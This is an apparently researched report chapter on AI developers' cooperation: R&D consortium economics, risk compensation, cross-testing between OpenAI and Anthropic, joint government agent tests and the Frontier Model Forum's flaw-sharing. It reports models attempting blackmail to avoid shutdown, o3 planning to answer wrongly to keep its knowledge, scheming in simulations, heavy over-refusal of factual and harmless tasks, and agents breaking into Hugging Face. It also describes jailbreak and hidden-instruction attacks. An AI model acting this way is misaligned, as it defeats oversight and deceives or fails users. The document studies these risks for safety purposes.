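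d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, an erratum to the original article, corrected its ranking for low spillovers. When *q* is 0.4 or less, companies that compete in both research and production come closest to the socially best amount of research. The erratum also discusses what determines *q*. General research leaks more than work on a particular product, and partners can raise the spillover between them, up to 1 if they run a joint laboratory. A published method for detecting deception in a language model would therefore have a high spillover, while a filter tuned to one company's model would have a low one.

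Sharing results and agreeing on budgets have different effects. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) extends the analysis to ventures that share all their findings. If each member still chooses its own research budget, the venture makes less technological progress than the companies would make separately, and prices are higher. A venture whose members also set their research budgets together produces the largest combined benefit for companies and customers when the companies compete by choosing quantities, and in most cases when they compete on price.

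The formulas above show the same pattern if *q* rises to 1. With the numbers used before, and a spillover of either 0.2 or 0.8, each company working separately can use 3.16 units of research, including what leaks from its rival. If the companies share all their findings but set their budgets separately, this falls to 2.86, because each leaves more of the work to the other. If they also set their budgets jointly, it rises to 8. An AI consortium that circulates findings but lets each member decide how much to contribute resembles the case with full sharing and separate budgets.

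These models describe research that lowers production costs in an industry where every company joins. Neither condition fits AI safety well. But free-riding does not depend on what the research is for, and it gets worse if outsiders can use the results without contributing.

### What the members of SEMATECH spent

The best-known test of these ideas is SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 US semiconductor companies formed in 1987 to improve American chip manufacturing, which was losing ground to Japan. Congress had loosened antitrust rules for joint research three years earlier. The budget was about $200 million a year, of which the US Defense Department paid nearly half. Members contributed 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and sent about 220 of the 400 technical staff.

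In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared two explanations of what the consortium did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it bound them to do more of the research that spills over to others. This could have raised their total spending by at most the amount they contributed, about $100 million a year. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, their spending should have fallen because they no longer had to duplicate one another's work.

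Members could save a lot because each had access to the research that everyone's contributions funded. Suppose 14 companies of equal size each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches the total. The consortium's research budget is then 28% of one company's sales. If a tenth of that research replaces work a company would have done itself, the company can cut its own research spending by 2.8% of sales and save 1.8% after paying its contribution.

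Irwin and Klenow used 689 annual observations of 71 semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993 to compare research spending as a share of sales at SEMATECH members and non-members. They allowed for lasting differences between companies, for the companies' ages and for changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending, including their contributions to the consortium, by about $300 million a year, and concluded that the sharing hypothesis fitted better.

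The estimate is weaker than that figure suggests because the sample contained only six of the 14 members, and companies chose whether to join. SEMATECH may also have changed what non-members spent, which the comparison would not show. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 companies, five replied. Three reported no effect on their total research spending, and two said they had been able to spend less.

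Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, describe the estimated effect as small and only marginally significant. They also object to the conclusion Irwin and Klenow drew from it. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, companies that commit to joint research budgets may spend less than before if spillovers are low, so a fall in spending could come from commitment as well as from sharing.

Other evidence suggests that members valued the work. After the subsidy ended in 1996, they went on funding the consortium, at higher levels than before. A study by Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but had little effect on those of companies that mainly made chips, such as Intel. Some non-members seemed to benefit too. But three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining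 that the consortium had turned from developing manufacturing processes to giving money to equipment suppliers.

The most useful lesson for AI safety is that a successful consortium can reduce its members' research budgets. The companies may have learned as much while spending less, because they duplicated less work. But Irwin and Klenow did not trace how the companies used the savings, and their estimates for profits, investment and productivity were much less informative. If AI developers saved on safety research in the same way, nothing in the SEMATECH record suggests that they would spend the savings on more safety.

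### Why safer methods can leave the risk unchanged

Even if developers spend the whole saving on better safety methods, they may then build more dangerous systems because those methods make each risky step less dangerous. This is called risk compensation. A cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster, though usually not so much faster that the helmet becomes useless. The effect can be stronger among competing companies, because a company that uses the new margin of safety to improve performance may take business from one that does not.

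Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying AI competition, explains this with a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe (2022). Each company chooses a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough in safety research shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. Companies then move along the new curve towards higher performance, which can cancel the entire gain in safety.

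*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives the equations of a closely related model, and a simplified version provides a numerical example. Two developers each choose a level of performance, *p*. A developer's chance of winning the market is its share of their combined performance. The odds that its system causes no disaster are *A*/*p*², where *A* is the quality of the safety methods that both developers use. A disaster at either developer destroys the prize. For simplicity, extra performance costs nothing, and neither developer can spend more on safety.

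When two developers are evenly matched, a 1% increase in one developer's performance raises its chance of winning by about 0.5% in relative terms. It also lowers that developer's chance of avoiding a disaster by 2% times its current probability of causing one. The two effects balance when that probability is 25%. With both developers at 25%, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

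Suppose that joint research makes *A* four times as large. If performance stayed the same, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster would improve from 3 to 1 to 12 to 1, and the combined risk would fall to 15%. But the balance is still at a 25% risk for each developer, because it does not depend on *A*. Both developers double their performance, neither gains on the other, and the combined risk returns to 44%. Greater fear of a disaster lowers the risk, but the developers still use the whole improvement for performance. If a disaster also caused each developer a loss equal to half the value of the prize, the combined risk would be 23% both before and after the breakthrough.

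The outcome changes when developers reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose the technology in the example allows at most twice the original performance. The first fourfold improvement in safety methods does not reduce the risk, but a second cuts it to 15% because developers cannot respond by raising performance further. Small safety improvements may therefore do most good among reckless companies, which already operate at the boundary, while cautious companies have more room to raise performance. A safety discovery may also help researchers extend the boundary, which would undo some of the benefit.

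A safety improvement can even raise the total risk in this family of models. According to Modeling Cooperation, this requires both an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for how performance decides the winner, a combination the group thinks is highly unlikely in practice. A partial or complete loss of the benefit happens more easily, especially when competition is strong, when much of the harm falls on outsiders and when no regulator limits the risk.

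Pooling may lower the cost of both safety and performance, for example when partners share computing power. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing power makes two identical developers less safe if the extra performance raises risk by more than the extra spending on safety lowers it. In their main illustration, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. If the odds of avoiding a disaster fall with the square of performance, doubling the computing power used for both lowers those odds by 29%. If the odds fall only with the square root of performance, the same doubling raises them by 19%.

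Help that reaches only one developer can have the opposite effect. In the same model, subsidizing a single developer may reduce safety, even when that developer is somewhat more cautious than the others. A very large subsidy, however, makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can hardly compete and the subsidized developer can take care without falling behind. A consortium could therefore do harm if it gives its members a slight advantage over outsiders, but not if the advantage is overwhelming. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed value, so that a developer far in front gains nothing from going further.

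### How much of the benefit a faster race gives back

In Gan's model of three racing developers, risk compensation offsets only part of the gain from more productive safety research. Gan raised the safety yield, which is the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research adds, while keeping the prize and the underlying dangers the same. The table compares the risk if developers kept half of their computing power in capability research with the risk after they adjust that share.

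| Safety yield, compared with the main scenario | Risk if the research share stays at 50% | Research share that racing developers choose | Risk after they adjust | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Better safety research leaves less hazard for a month of delay to remove. Developers speed up because delay is then slightly less valuable, while the commercial reasons to hurry are as strong as before. In the last row, developers have no more computing power to move into capability research, which limits how much of the benefit they can lose.

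Gan also raised the share of computing power that every developer must spend on safety research from 5% to 25%. Because of diminishing returns, five times the computing power makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. If the research share stayed at 50%, the risk would be about 46% according to the model's equations. But racing developers raise that share to 75%, the most the new requirement allows, and the risk is 53.6%. Under a common rule on research shares, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

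Suppose that the model's three developers share all their safety findings, that none of their work overlaps and that each keeps its safety share at 5%. Each then benefits from three times as much safety research, and its knowledge grows about 1.37 times as fast. Interpolating between the nearest rows of the table gives a risk of roughly 63% after the race adjusts. If each developer instead cut its safety share to a third of 5%, the pool would provide only as much knowledge as each had before. The risk would stay at 75%, and the computing power they saved would go to serving customers.

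The difference between 63% and 75% depends entirely on whether members keep up their own spending. Gan's model cannot predict whether they would, because it fixes the safety share in advance and leaves revenue from customers out of the developers' goals. Its loss of 26% to 34% therefore covers only risk compensation and excludes any cuts to safety budgets. This loss also depends on the assumed safety yield. If safety research were only three quarters as productive as in the main scenario, racing developers would put everything they could into capability research, and the risk would reach 89%.

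If pooling frees money without restricting its use, it would probably have the same effect as any other increase in developers' resources. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such an increase can raise or lower risk, depending on the number of competitors.

### A fee that turns joint gains into safety research

One way to make sure some of the gain goes to safety work is to collect that share when companies cooperate. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a matchmaker that pairs AI developers for voluntary deals to share computing power, data and discoveries about model design. The matchmaker charges a fee for each deal and spends it on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. "Pigouvian" refers to economist Arthur Pigou's idea of taxing an activity by the amount of harm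 it does to others.

Kapelko argues that deals of this kind would do harm without the fee because they make each partner more valuable and more capable. Each partner would then sooner find it worthwhile to release a dangerous system, leaving less time for safety research. The argument concerns cooperation on capabilities, so it doesn't apply to a consortium that shares only safety findings, unless those findings also speed up development.

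In a hypothetical example, two developers are worth 100 each, and a deal would make both 5% more valuable, a joint gain of 10. Finding suitable assets to exchange, drafting the contract and checking compliance would cost them 12 on their own, so they don't cooperate. A matchmaker that does this work cheaply and charges 3 leaves them 7 to divide. They could later try to avoid the fee by dealing directly, but the matchmaker would then exclude them from future deals, which Kapelko expects to be worth more than the fee.

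In this example, 30% of the joint gain goes to safety research. The developers keep the rest and are not required to spend it on safety. The proposal therefore depends on whether the fee is large enough to make up for the faster race. Kapelko sets the fee equal to the expected damage that the deal adds.

Suppose the developers' value grows by 20% a year, they plan five years of safety research before release, and each year of research brings a 10% rate of progress towards a safe system. By Kapelko's formula, the deal brings release forward by half a year and lowers the chance that the released system is safe by about three percentage points. The fee is 3 if an unsafe release would do damage worth 100, and 30 if the damage would be 1,000. A fee of 30 is three times the deal's total gain of 10, so nobody would sign. More productive partnerships don't solve this, because the fee in the formula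 grows in proportion to the gain.

Kapelko expects the gains to far exceed any reasonable fee, but this holds only if the damage is moderate compared with the value of the companies. For a catastrophe, the correct fee would probably stop the deals, which may be the right result but would leave the safety fund empty. A lower fee that developers would accept, say 8, would cover only about a quarter of the added damage, so the deal would make the world safer only if the research it funded were worth nearly four times its cost.

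The fund must also avoid speeding up AI development itself. Work on understanding how models think, for example, can help engineers build stronger ones. Kapelko calls the share of funded work that advances capabilities *ρ* and derives a limit for it:

*ρ* < *safety effect* / (*safety effect* + *leakage effect*).

The safety effect is larger when money buys more safety and dangerous systems are further away. The leakage effect is larger when misdirected money speeds up capabilities more and when more safety work remains. If the two effects are equal, the limit on leakage is half of the funded work. Above the limit, no number of deals will allow safety research to finish before dangerous systems arrive, and each extra deal makes matters worse.

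That result relies on the simplifying assumption that safety learning in earlier years proceeded at today's rate. In a stricter version, any leakage makes a very large programme counterproductive. Once leakage dominates, quadrupling the number of deals would halve the time needed to make AI safe but cut the time before a dangerous release to a quarter. Kapelko proposes funding only projects whose results have a low correlation with general gains in model capability, but concedes that researchers have no agreed way to apply such a test to interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

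Kapelko's equations also add the fund's research to a fixed amount of existing safety work. If developers treated the fund as a substitute for their own safety teams, as SEMATECH's members may have treated its laboratory, the total could grow by much less than the fees collected. A matchmaker could guard against this by making it a condition of the deal that each partner maintain its safety budget, but it would then have to inspect the partners' accounts and decide which projects count as safety research.

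## Testing one another's models

Developers can only fix the safety flaws they know about. Each developer tests its own models but may overlook dangers that another team would check for. In a cross-evaluation, one developer tests another's model. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the first major one in the summer of 2025, and government institutes have since run joint tests of AI agents.

### What a second tester can find

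A second team may work from a different threat model, which is an account of who or what could cause harm and how. One company might worry mostly about users who trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, and another about AI agents that sabotage the code of the company using them. Even teams that worry about the same danger will probably write different tests for it.

Suppose a developer's own tests catch 80% of the serious flaws in its model, and a rival's tests catch 60%. If the two sets of tests miss flaws independently, only 8% escape both. But if the rival finds only flaws that the developer already found, 20% still escape. The number of new flaws the rival finds therefore matters more than the total it reports.

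The overlap between the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Suppose the developer finds 40 flaws and the rival finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The rival has found half of the developer's 40. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is about 60. Together the teams know of 50, so about 10 remain. Biologists use a similar method to count wild animals. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Companies could publish it without describing any flaw.

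A company testing a rival's model has a reason to be harsh, because it may win customers if the model looks dangerous. If the two companies are testing each other's models, it also has a reason to be gentle. Testers with no product of their own lack the first incentive, though they may depend on the developer for access or money. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while doubts remain about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

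### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The two companies ran their tests in June and July 2025. OpenAI (2025) examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. This protected Anthropic's trade secrets because OpenAI did not need the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) or training data. However, OpenAI's testers could study only what the models wrote, not their internal workings.

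Even public access can cause disputes between rivals. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August, the month the results came out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A company that gives a rival's safety team access to its model has to trust that the model's answers will not be used in a competing product.

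For the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models. A developer might, for example, run a separate filter that blocks questions about weapons before they reach the model. With such a filter switched off, testers can see how the model itself responds, but they learn less about what an ordinary customer could get from the finished product.

Each company ran its own internal tests on the other's models, with few adjustments, and both published their findings. OpenAI's report, dated 27 August, already discusses lessons from Anthropic's tests, so the companies must have exchanged results beforehand. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-5. The exercise therefore covered models that customers had been using for some time, and its results came too late to affect their release.

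### What the tests found

OpenAI compared the two Claude models with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can answer with or without this step.

The first group of tests checked whether a model obeys its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test that asked them to keep a password secret. In longer conversations where the operator's and the user's instructions conflicted, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3.

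The Claude models did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, such as translating or encoding it. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to questions about the past. Both listed effective tactics for promoting racism when asked what had worked historically, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

OpenAI tested for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, by asking factual questions without letting the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more and made more mistakes. On one set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. If half of each model's answers are right, a model that answers 30 out of 100 questions gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that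 answers all 100 gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Which model is safer depends on how much a mistake would harm the user.

The last group of tests looked for scheming, such as lying about a task or secretly breaking a promise. OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 simulated situations. In one, an agent was supposed to rewrite a test program and had information that its research funding would end if the measured success rate rose too high. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Reasoning did not reliably help, since Opus 4 did worse with it than without.

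Anthropic used AI agents based on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. An investigator agent also ran 50 audits of about 100 turns each on every model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion.

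Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. All the models tested sometimes encouraged a user's delusions, and all would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong motive. Anthropic was not acutely concerned that any of them would commit high-stakes sabotage or escape human control, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except o3.

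These results are some evidence against the fear that partners will soften their criticism. Anthropic reported that three of OpenAI's models would help with terrorism, and it ranked its own strongest tested model below o3. But readers cannot know what either company left out. OpenAI also discounted part of Claude's poor result on the jailbreak test. After rereading many of the answers, its staff concluded that mistakes by the automatic grader caused most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. They published examples that support this, but an outsider would need the full set of answers to check it.

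### Whether the findings changed a model

OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic's tests also confirmed what OpenAI's staff had seen, that OpenAI's reasoning models were more robust than its other models. OpenAI also valued the more unusual scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, which went beyond the areas it prioritised in its own testing.

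OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 improved on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. It attributed the improved resistance to misuse partly to Safe Completions, a new training method it had developed, and did not attribute any specific fix to Anthropic's findings. The exercise probably came too late to influence GPT-5 much, since OpenAI launched the model in early August, within weeks of the tests.

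OpenAI in turn recommended that Anthropic look at how often Claude refuses factual questions. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed a model as a result. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. Anyone can use it to test a model without first reaching an agreement with the model's developer.

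The 2025 exercise shows that a rival can find serious weaknesses, but it does not show whether any of them were new to the developer. A future exercise could settle this with little extra work. Each company would list the flaws it already knew about before seeing its partner's results. It would then rerun the partner's tests on its next model and publish how many flaws were new and how many it had repaired.

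### Why the scores are hard to compare

Both companies warned against treating their results as a ranking. OpenAI's staff had developed many of the tests by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. To test how models handle conflicts between operator and user, for example, they replayed conversations in which people had probed particular models for weaknesses. Claude may have scored well partly because it has different weaknesses, which those conversations did not test.

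OpenAI's models can receive a separate "developer message", but Claude has no equivalent, so OpenAI left developer messages out of the main comparison. Leaving them out made a large difference in a test that asked the models to act as maths tutors and withhold the answer. With a developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose to more than 0.75 out of 1, and o3's exceeded 0.98.

Anthropic also had difficulty testing OpenAI's models. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, most of Anthropic's tests gave instructions in a format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required the tester to write the beginning of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API does not allow outsiders to do. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because it was incompatible with Anthropic's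 testing software. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the results, and these models may have favoured answers that resembled their own.

Models may also behave differently when they realise they are being tested. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 learned that it was being tested and had reason to believe that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. In its written reasoning, it planned to answer several questions wrongly. A second tester can help if its scenarios are more realistic than the developer's, but not if both sets look equally artificial.

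### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have set up their own testing bodies, which do not sell models. In November 2024, nine countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union began coordinating this work through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

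*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an earlier exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

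To test for fraud and leaks, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. In others, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third kind required care, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password. All the tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

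The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates understate how safe the models were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in one of these ways.

The Canadian institute's work on Farsi shows what local testers can add. Both models passed fewer tasks in Farsi than in English overall, but the smaller one scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi on sensitive information. The Canadian testers read the agents' steps and found that the models' Farsi was often too weak for them to finish what they had started. A developer who saw only the scores might have mistaken this for a stronger safeguard. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the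 language improves.

The testers did not always agree on what counted as safe. Some thought an agent could send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and others did not. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as impossible to assess. Two language models also served as judges. Depending on the language, one gave different verdicts from the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models' verdicts were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, but a judge model sometimes passed it because the harm was incomplete.

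The agents sometimes noticed that their surroundings were artificial. In English-language tests, the testers saw this at least twice with the larger model and five times with the smaller one. One agent filled in an official application with a false identity and then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. It is hard to tell whether an agent like this would refuse the same request in real life or is only using the simulation as an excuse to comply.

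In the cyberattack tests, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two other models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's. Each model attempted each of the 79 easier puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of these puzzles in some attempts but not others, and the other model was similarly inconsistent on 39. Two testers who each ran the same model once on such a puzzle could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even with identical settings.

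The repeated attempts also matter for judging danger, because an attacker may need only one success. An agent that breaks into a system in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults are dangerous in a safety test because they make a model look less capable of harm than it is.

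Seah and colleagues mainly wanted to improve testing methods, and they do not name the models, so outsiders cannot find out whether any developer used the results to fix one of them.

### Common methods and common benchmarks

The institutes have since begun to agree on methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always score answers the same way but choose prompts and settings to suit what they want to find out. They should use the same prompt for both models when testing which responds better to it, but look for the prompts that suit a model best when testing the most it can do, since a model may do badly only because of the prompt.

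This would have helped with some of the problems in the 2025 exercise, but OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly testing things the guide does not cover: jailbreaks, agents and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The network plans to give particular attention to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

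Testers also have to decide how much to reveal. A tester who sends questions through a rival's API shows them to the rival, which could then train on them and raise its model's score without making the model safer. In an article that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

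MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, instead gives every chatbot the same test. Its AILuminate benchmark scores answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so developers cannot train on them. This makes its scores easier to compare than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a higher score for a later model does not show that the benchmark caused the improvement.

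### Cross-testing in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to another agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. That shows continued interest, but it is not evidence that the companies ran new tests or made repairs.

Other testing has continued without a mutual exchange. In 2025 Anthropic reported experiments in which models from across the industry, including its own, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. One of its five authors works at UK AISI. Such a study does not need the other developers' consent, so they cannot bargain over its conclusions, but they also have no duty to respond.

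Developers are also turning to outside groups. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, works with Anthropic and OpenAI on some of its evaluations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. An outside group can apply similar methods to several companies' models without the companies having to show them to a competitor's staff.

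Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could make such testing routine. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the body would test advanced models before deployment, an idea Demis Hassabis proposed in a July essay. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027 and intend to run it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Testing before deployment would let a developer fix a flaw before customers encounter it, which the 2025 exercise could not do. It would also require companies to show unreleased models to outsiders, which would put trade secrets at greater risk than testing through a public API.

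## Sharing reports of flaws, threats and incidents

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each learned about weaknesses in its own models. Other companies' models may have the same weaknesses, because developers build them in similar ways. A trick that gets one chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen may work on others, and their makers may not find out until somebody tells them or an attacker uses it. The Frontier Model Forum runs a permanent channel for its members to warn one another.

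### What the FMF agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what rivals could safely tell one another, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The resulting agreement of March 2025 initially covered only the Forum's members. Nothing the Forum has published requires members to report flaws they find, or stops a member that never reports anything from reading the others' reports.

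The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model that an attacker could exploit, such as jailbreaks or the effects of poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and a report might describe the attackers, their methods or the traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

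The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, focusing on dangers to national security and public safety. The scope would probably exclude a chatbot's tendency to encourage a user's delusions, a fault Anthropic found in every model in the 2025 tests.

A company risks different things with each kind of report. A vulnerability report may reveal that its own product is unsafe. A threat report usually presents the company as a victim. A report on a dangerous capability shows competitors how strong an unreleased model is, and perhaps how its developers made it that strong.

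To make sharing such reports less risky, the Frontier Model Forum built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure, which keeps the exchange confidential, protects intellectual property and keeps members within competition law. Its brief of May 2026 lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn, including repairing their own systems, improving their safety tests, detecting attacks and generating training data that closes a known safety gap. They may not use it to build a better product. That limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read how a rival's model learned to hack cannot forget it when planning the next training run.

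### From discovery to a repair elsewhere

The Forum has not published its full procedure, but its documents imply a sequence. Suppose a tester at one member company finds that a model will describe how to disable a power grid if the request is split into harmless-looking pieces. The company would first decide whether the flaw belongs to one of the three categories and whether it is willing to tell its rivals. If so, it would write a report that leaves out trade secrets but contains enough detail for others to reproduce the problem, and send it through the Forum's channel to the safety teams at other members.

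Each recipient tries the trick on its own models. If it works, engineers must find a fix, check that it does not make the model refuse ordinary questions about electricity, and install it. The first company may never hear whether any recipient installed a fix.

A report can fail at any of these points. If the company tells its rivals about 80% of the relevant flaws it finds, 80% of those reports are clear enough for the rivals to reproduce the flaw, and they repair 80% of the flaws they reproduce, then they will repair only about half of the relevant flaws the company found.

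In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates incident response, in which the affected developer contains the damage and recovers from it, from both information sharing and incident reporting. The July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face could have involved all three. Stopping the agents and securing the affected systems is incident response. Notifying a government agency under a legal duty would be incident reporting. Telling Anthropic and Google how the agents got out, so that they could check their own test environments, would be information sharing.

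The Frontier Model Forum wants authorities to define reportable incidents narrowly. It argues that broad definitions would give officials too many trivial reports, and that very short deadlines would make reports unreliable because a company needs time to find the cause. Companies do need that time, but an authority could ask for a short notice at once and a full analysis later. The Forum also thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. Leaving them there is a larger problem, because the company that made the mistake then decides whether anyone hears of it. The Forum told a workshop at the US standards agency NIST in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so its own channel cannot solve this problem.

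### What the Forum has published about results

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 2026, reports that the Forum has used the exchange to pass flaws and jailbreaks between members and to develop documents and test data on "dual-use" prompts. These are questions that a student and an attacker might both ask. By May the Forum was more definite, writing that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

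It did not name any of those improvements. The Frontier Model Forum's main page on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only the original announcement, the February update and the May brief. None of these documents contains the number of reports, the share from each member, the time between a discovery and a warning, or the number of repairs that followed. The Forum has not published the agreement either.

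The six companies probably repaired some flaws, since they have large safety teams and traded jailbreaks for a year. But the published record does not show whether they exchanged many reports or only a handful about minor flaws, or whether one member supplies most of the information.

The earliest exchanges that the Forum has described concerned information that was already public. Before the agreement, the Forum briefed members on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports of people misusing its models, and made sure that researchers at other companies heard about them. This probably helped the recipients act faster, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted the risk of embarrassment when they published.

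### When sharing saves money and when it invites free-riding

Economists studied the incentives to share security information long before AI companies faced them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each protect a set of confidential data. They had in mind the sharing groups that the US government was encouraging in industries such as banking.

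In the model, a breach costs company *i* an amount *L*ᵢ. The probability of a breach, *P*, falls as the company spends more on security, *x*ᵢ, although each additional dollar helps less than the last. If the other company passes on a share *θ*ⱼ of what its own security spending produces, that also lowers the probability. Each company chooses its spending to minimise its total expected cost:

*P*(*x*ᵢ, *θ*ⱼ*x*ⱼ) × *L*ᵢ + *x*ᵢ.

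In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of shared work replaces a dollar of the recipient's own spending. Suppose two identical companies would each spend $10 on protection without sharing. If each shares half of its work, both can cut their spending by a third, to $10/1.5, or about $6.67. Each still has $10 worth of protection, about $6.67 from its own work and $3.33 from its partner's, so sharing saves money but makes neither company safer.

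Security improves if the partner's information makes a company's own protection more effective instead of just replacing it. In one of the paper's examples, the probability of a breach is 1/[(*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)], where *x* is the company's own spending and *y* is the help it receives. If a breach would cost 100, a company that receives no help spends 9 and has a 10% chance of a breach. With help worth 3, it spends only 4, and the chance falls to 5%.

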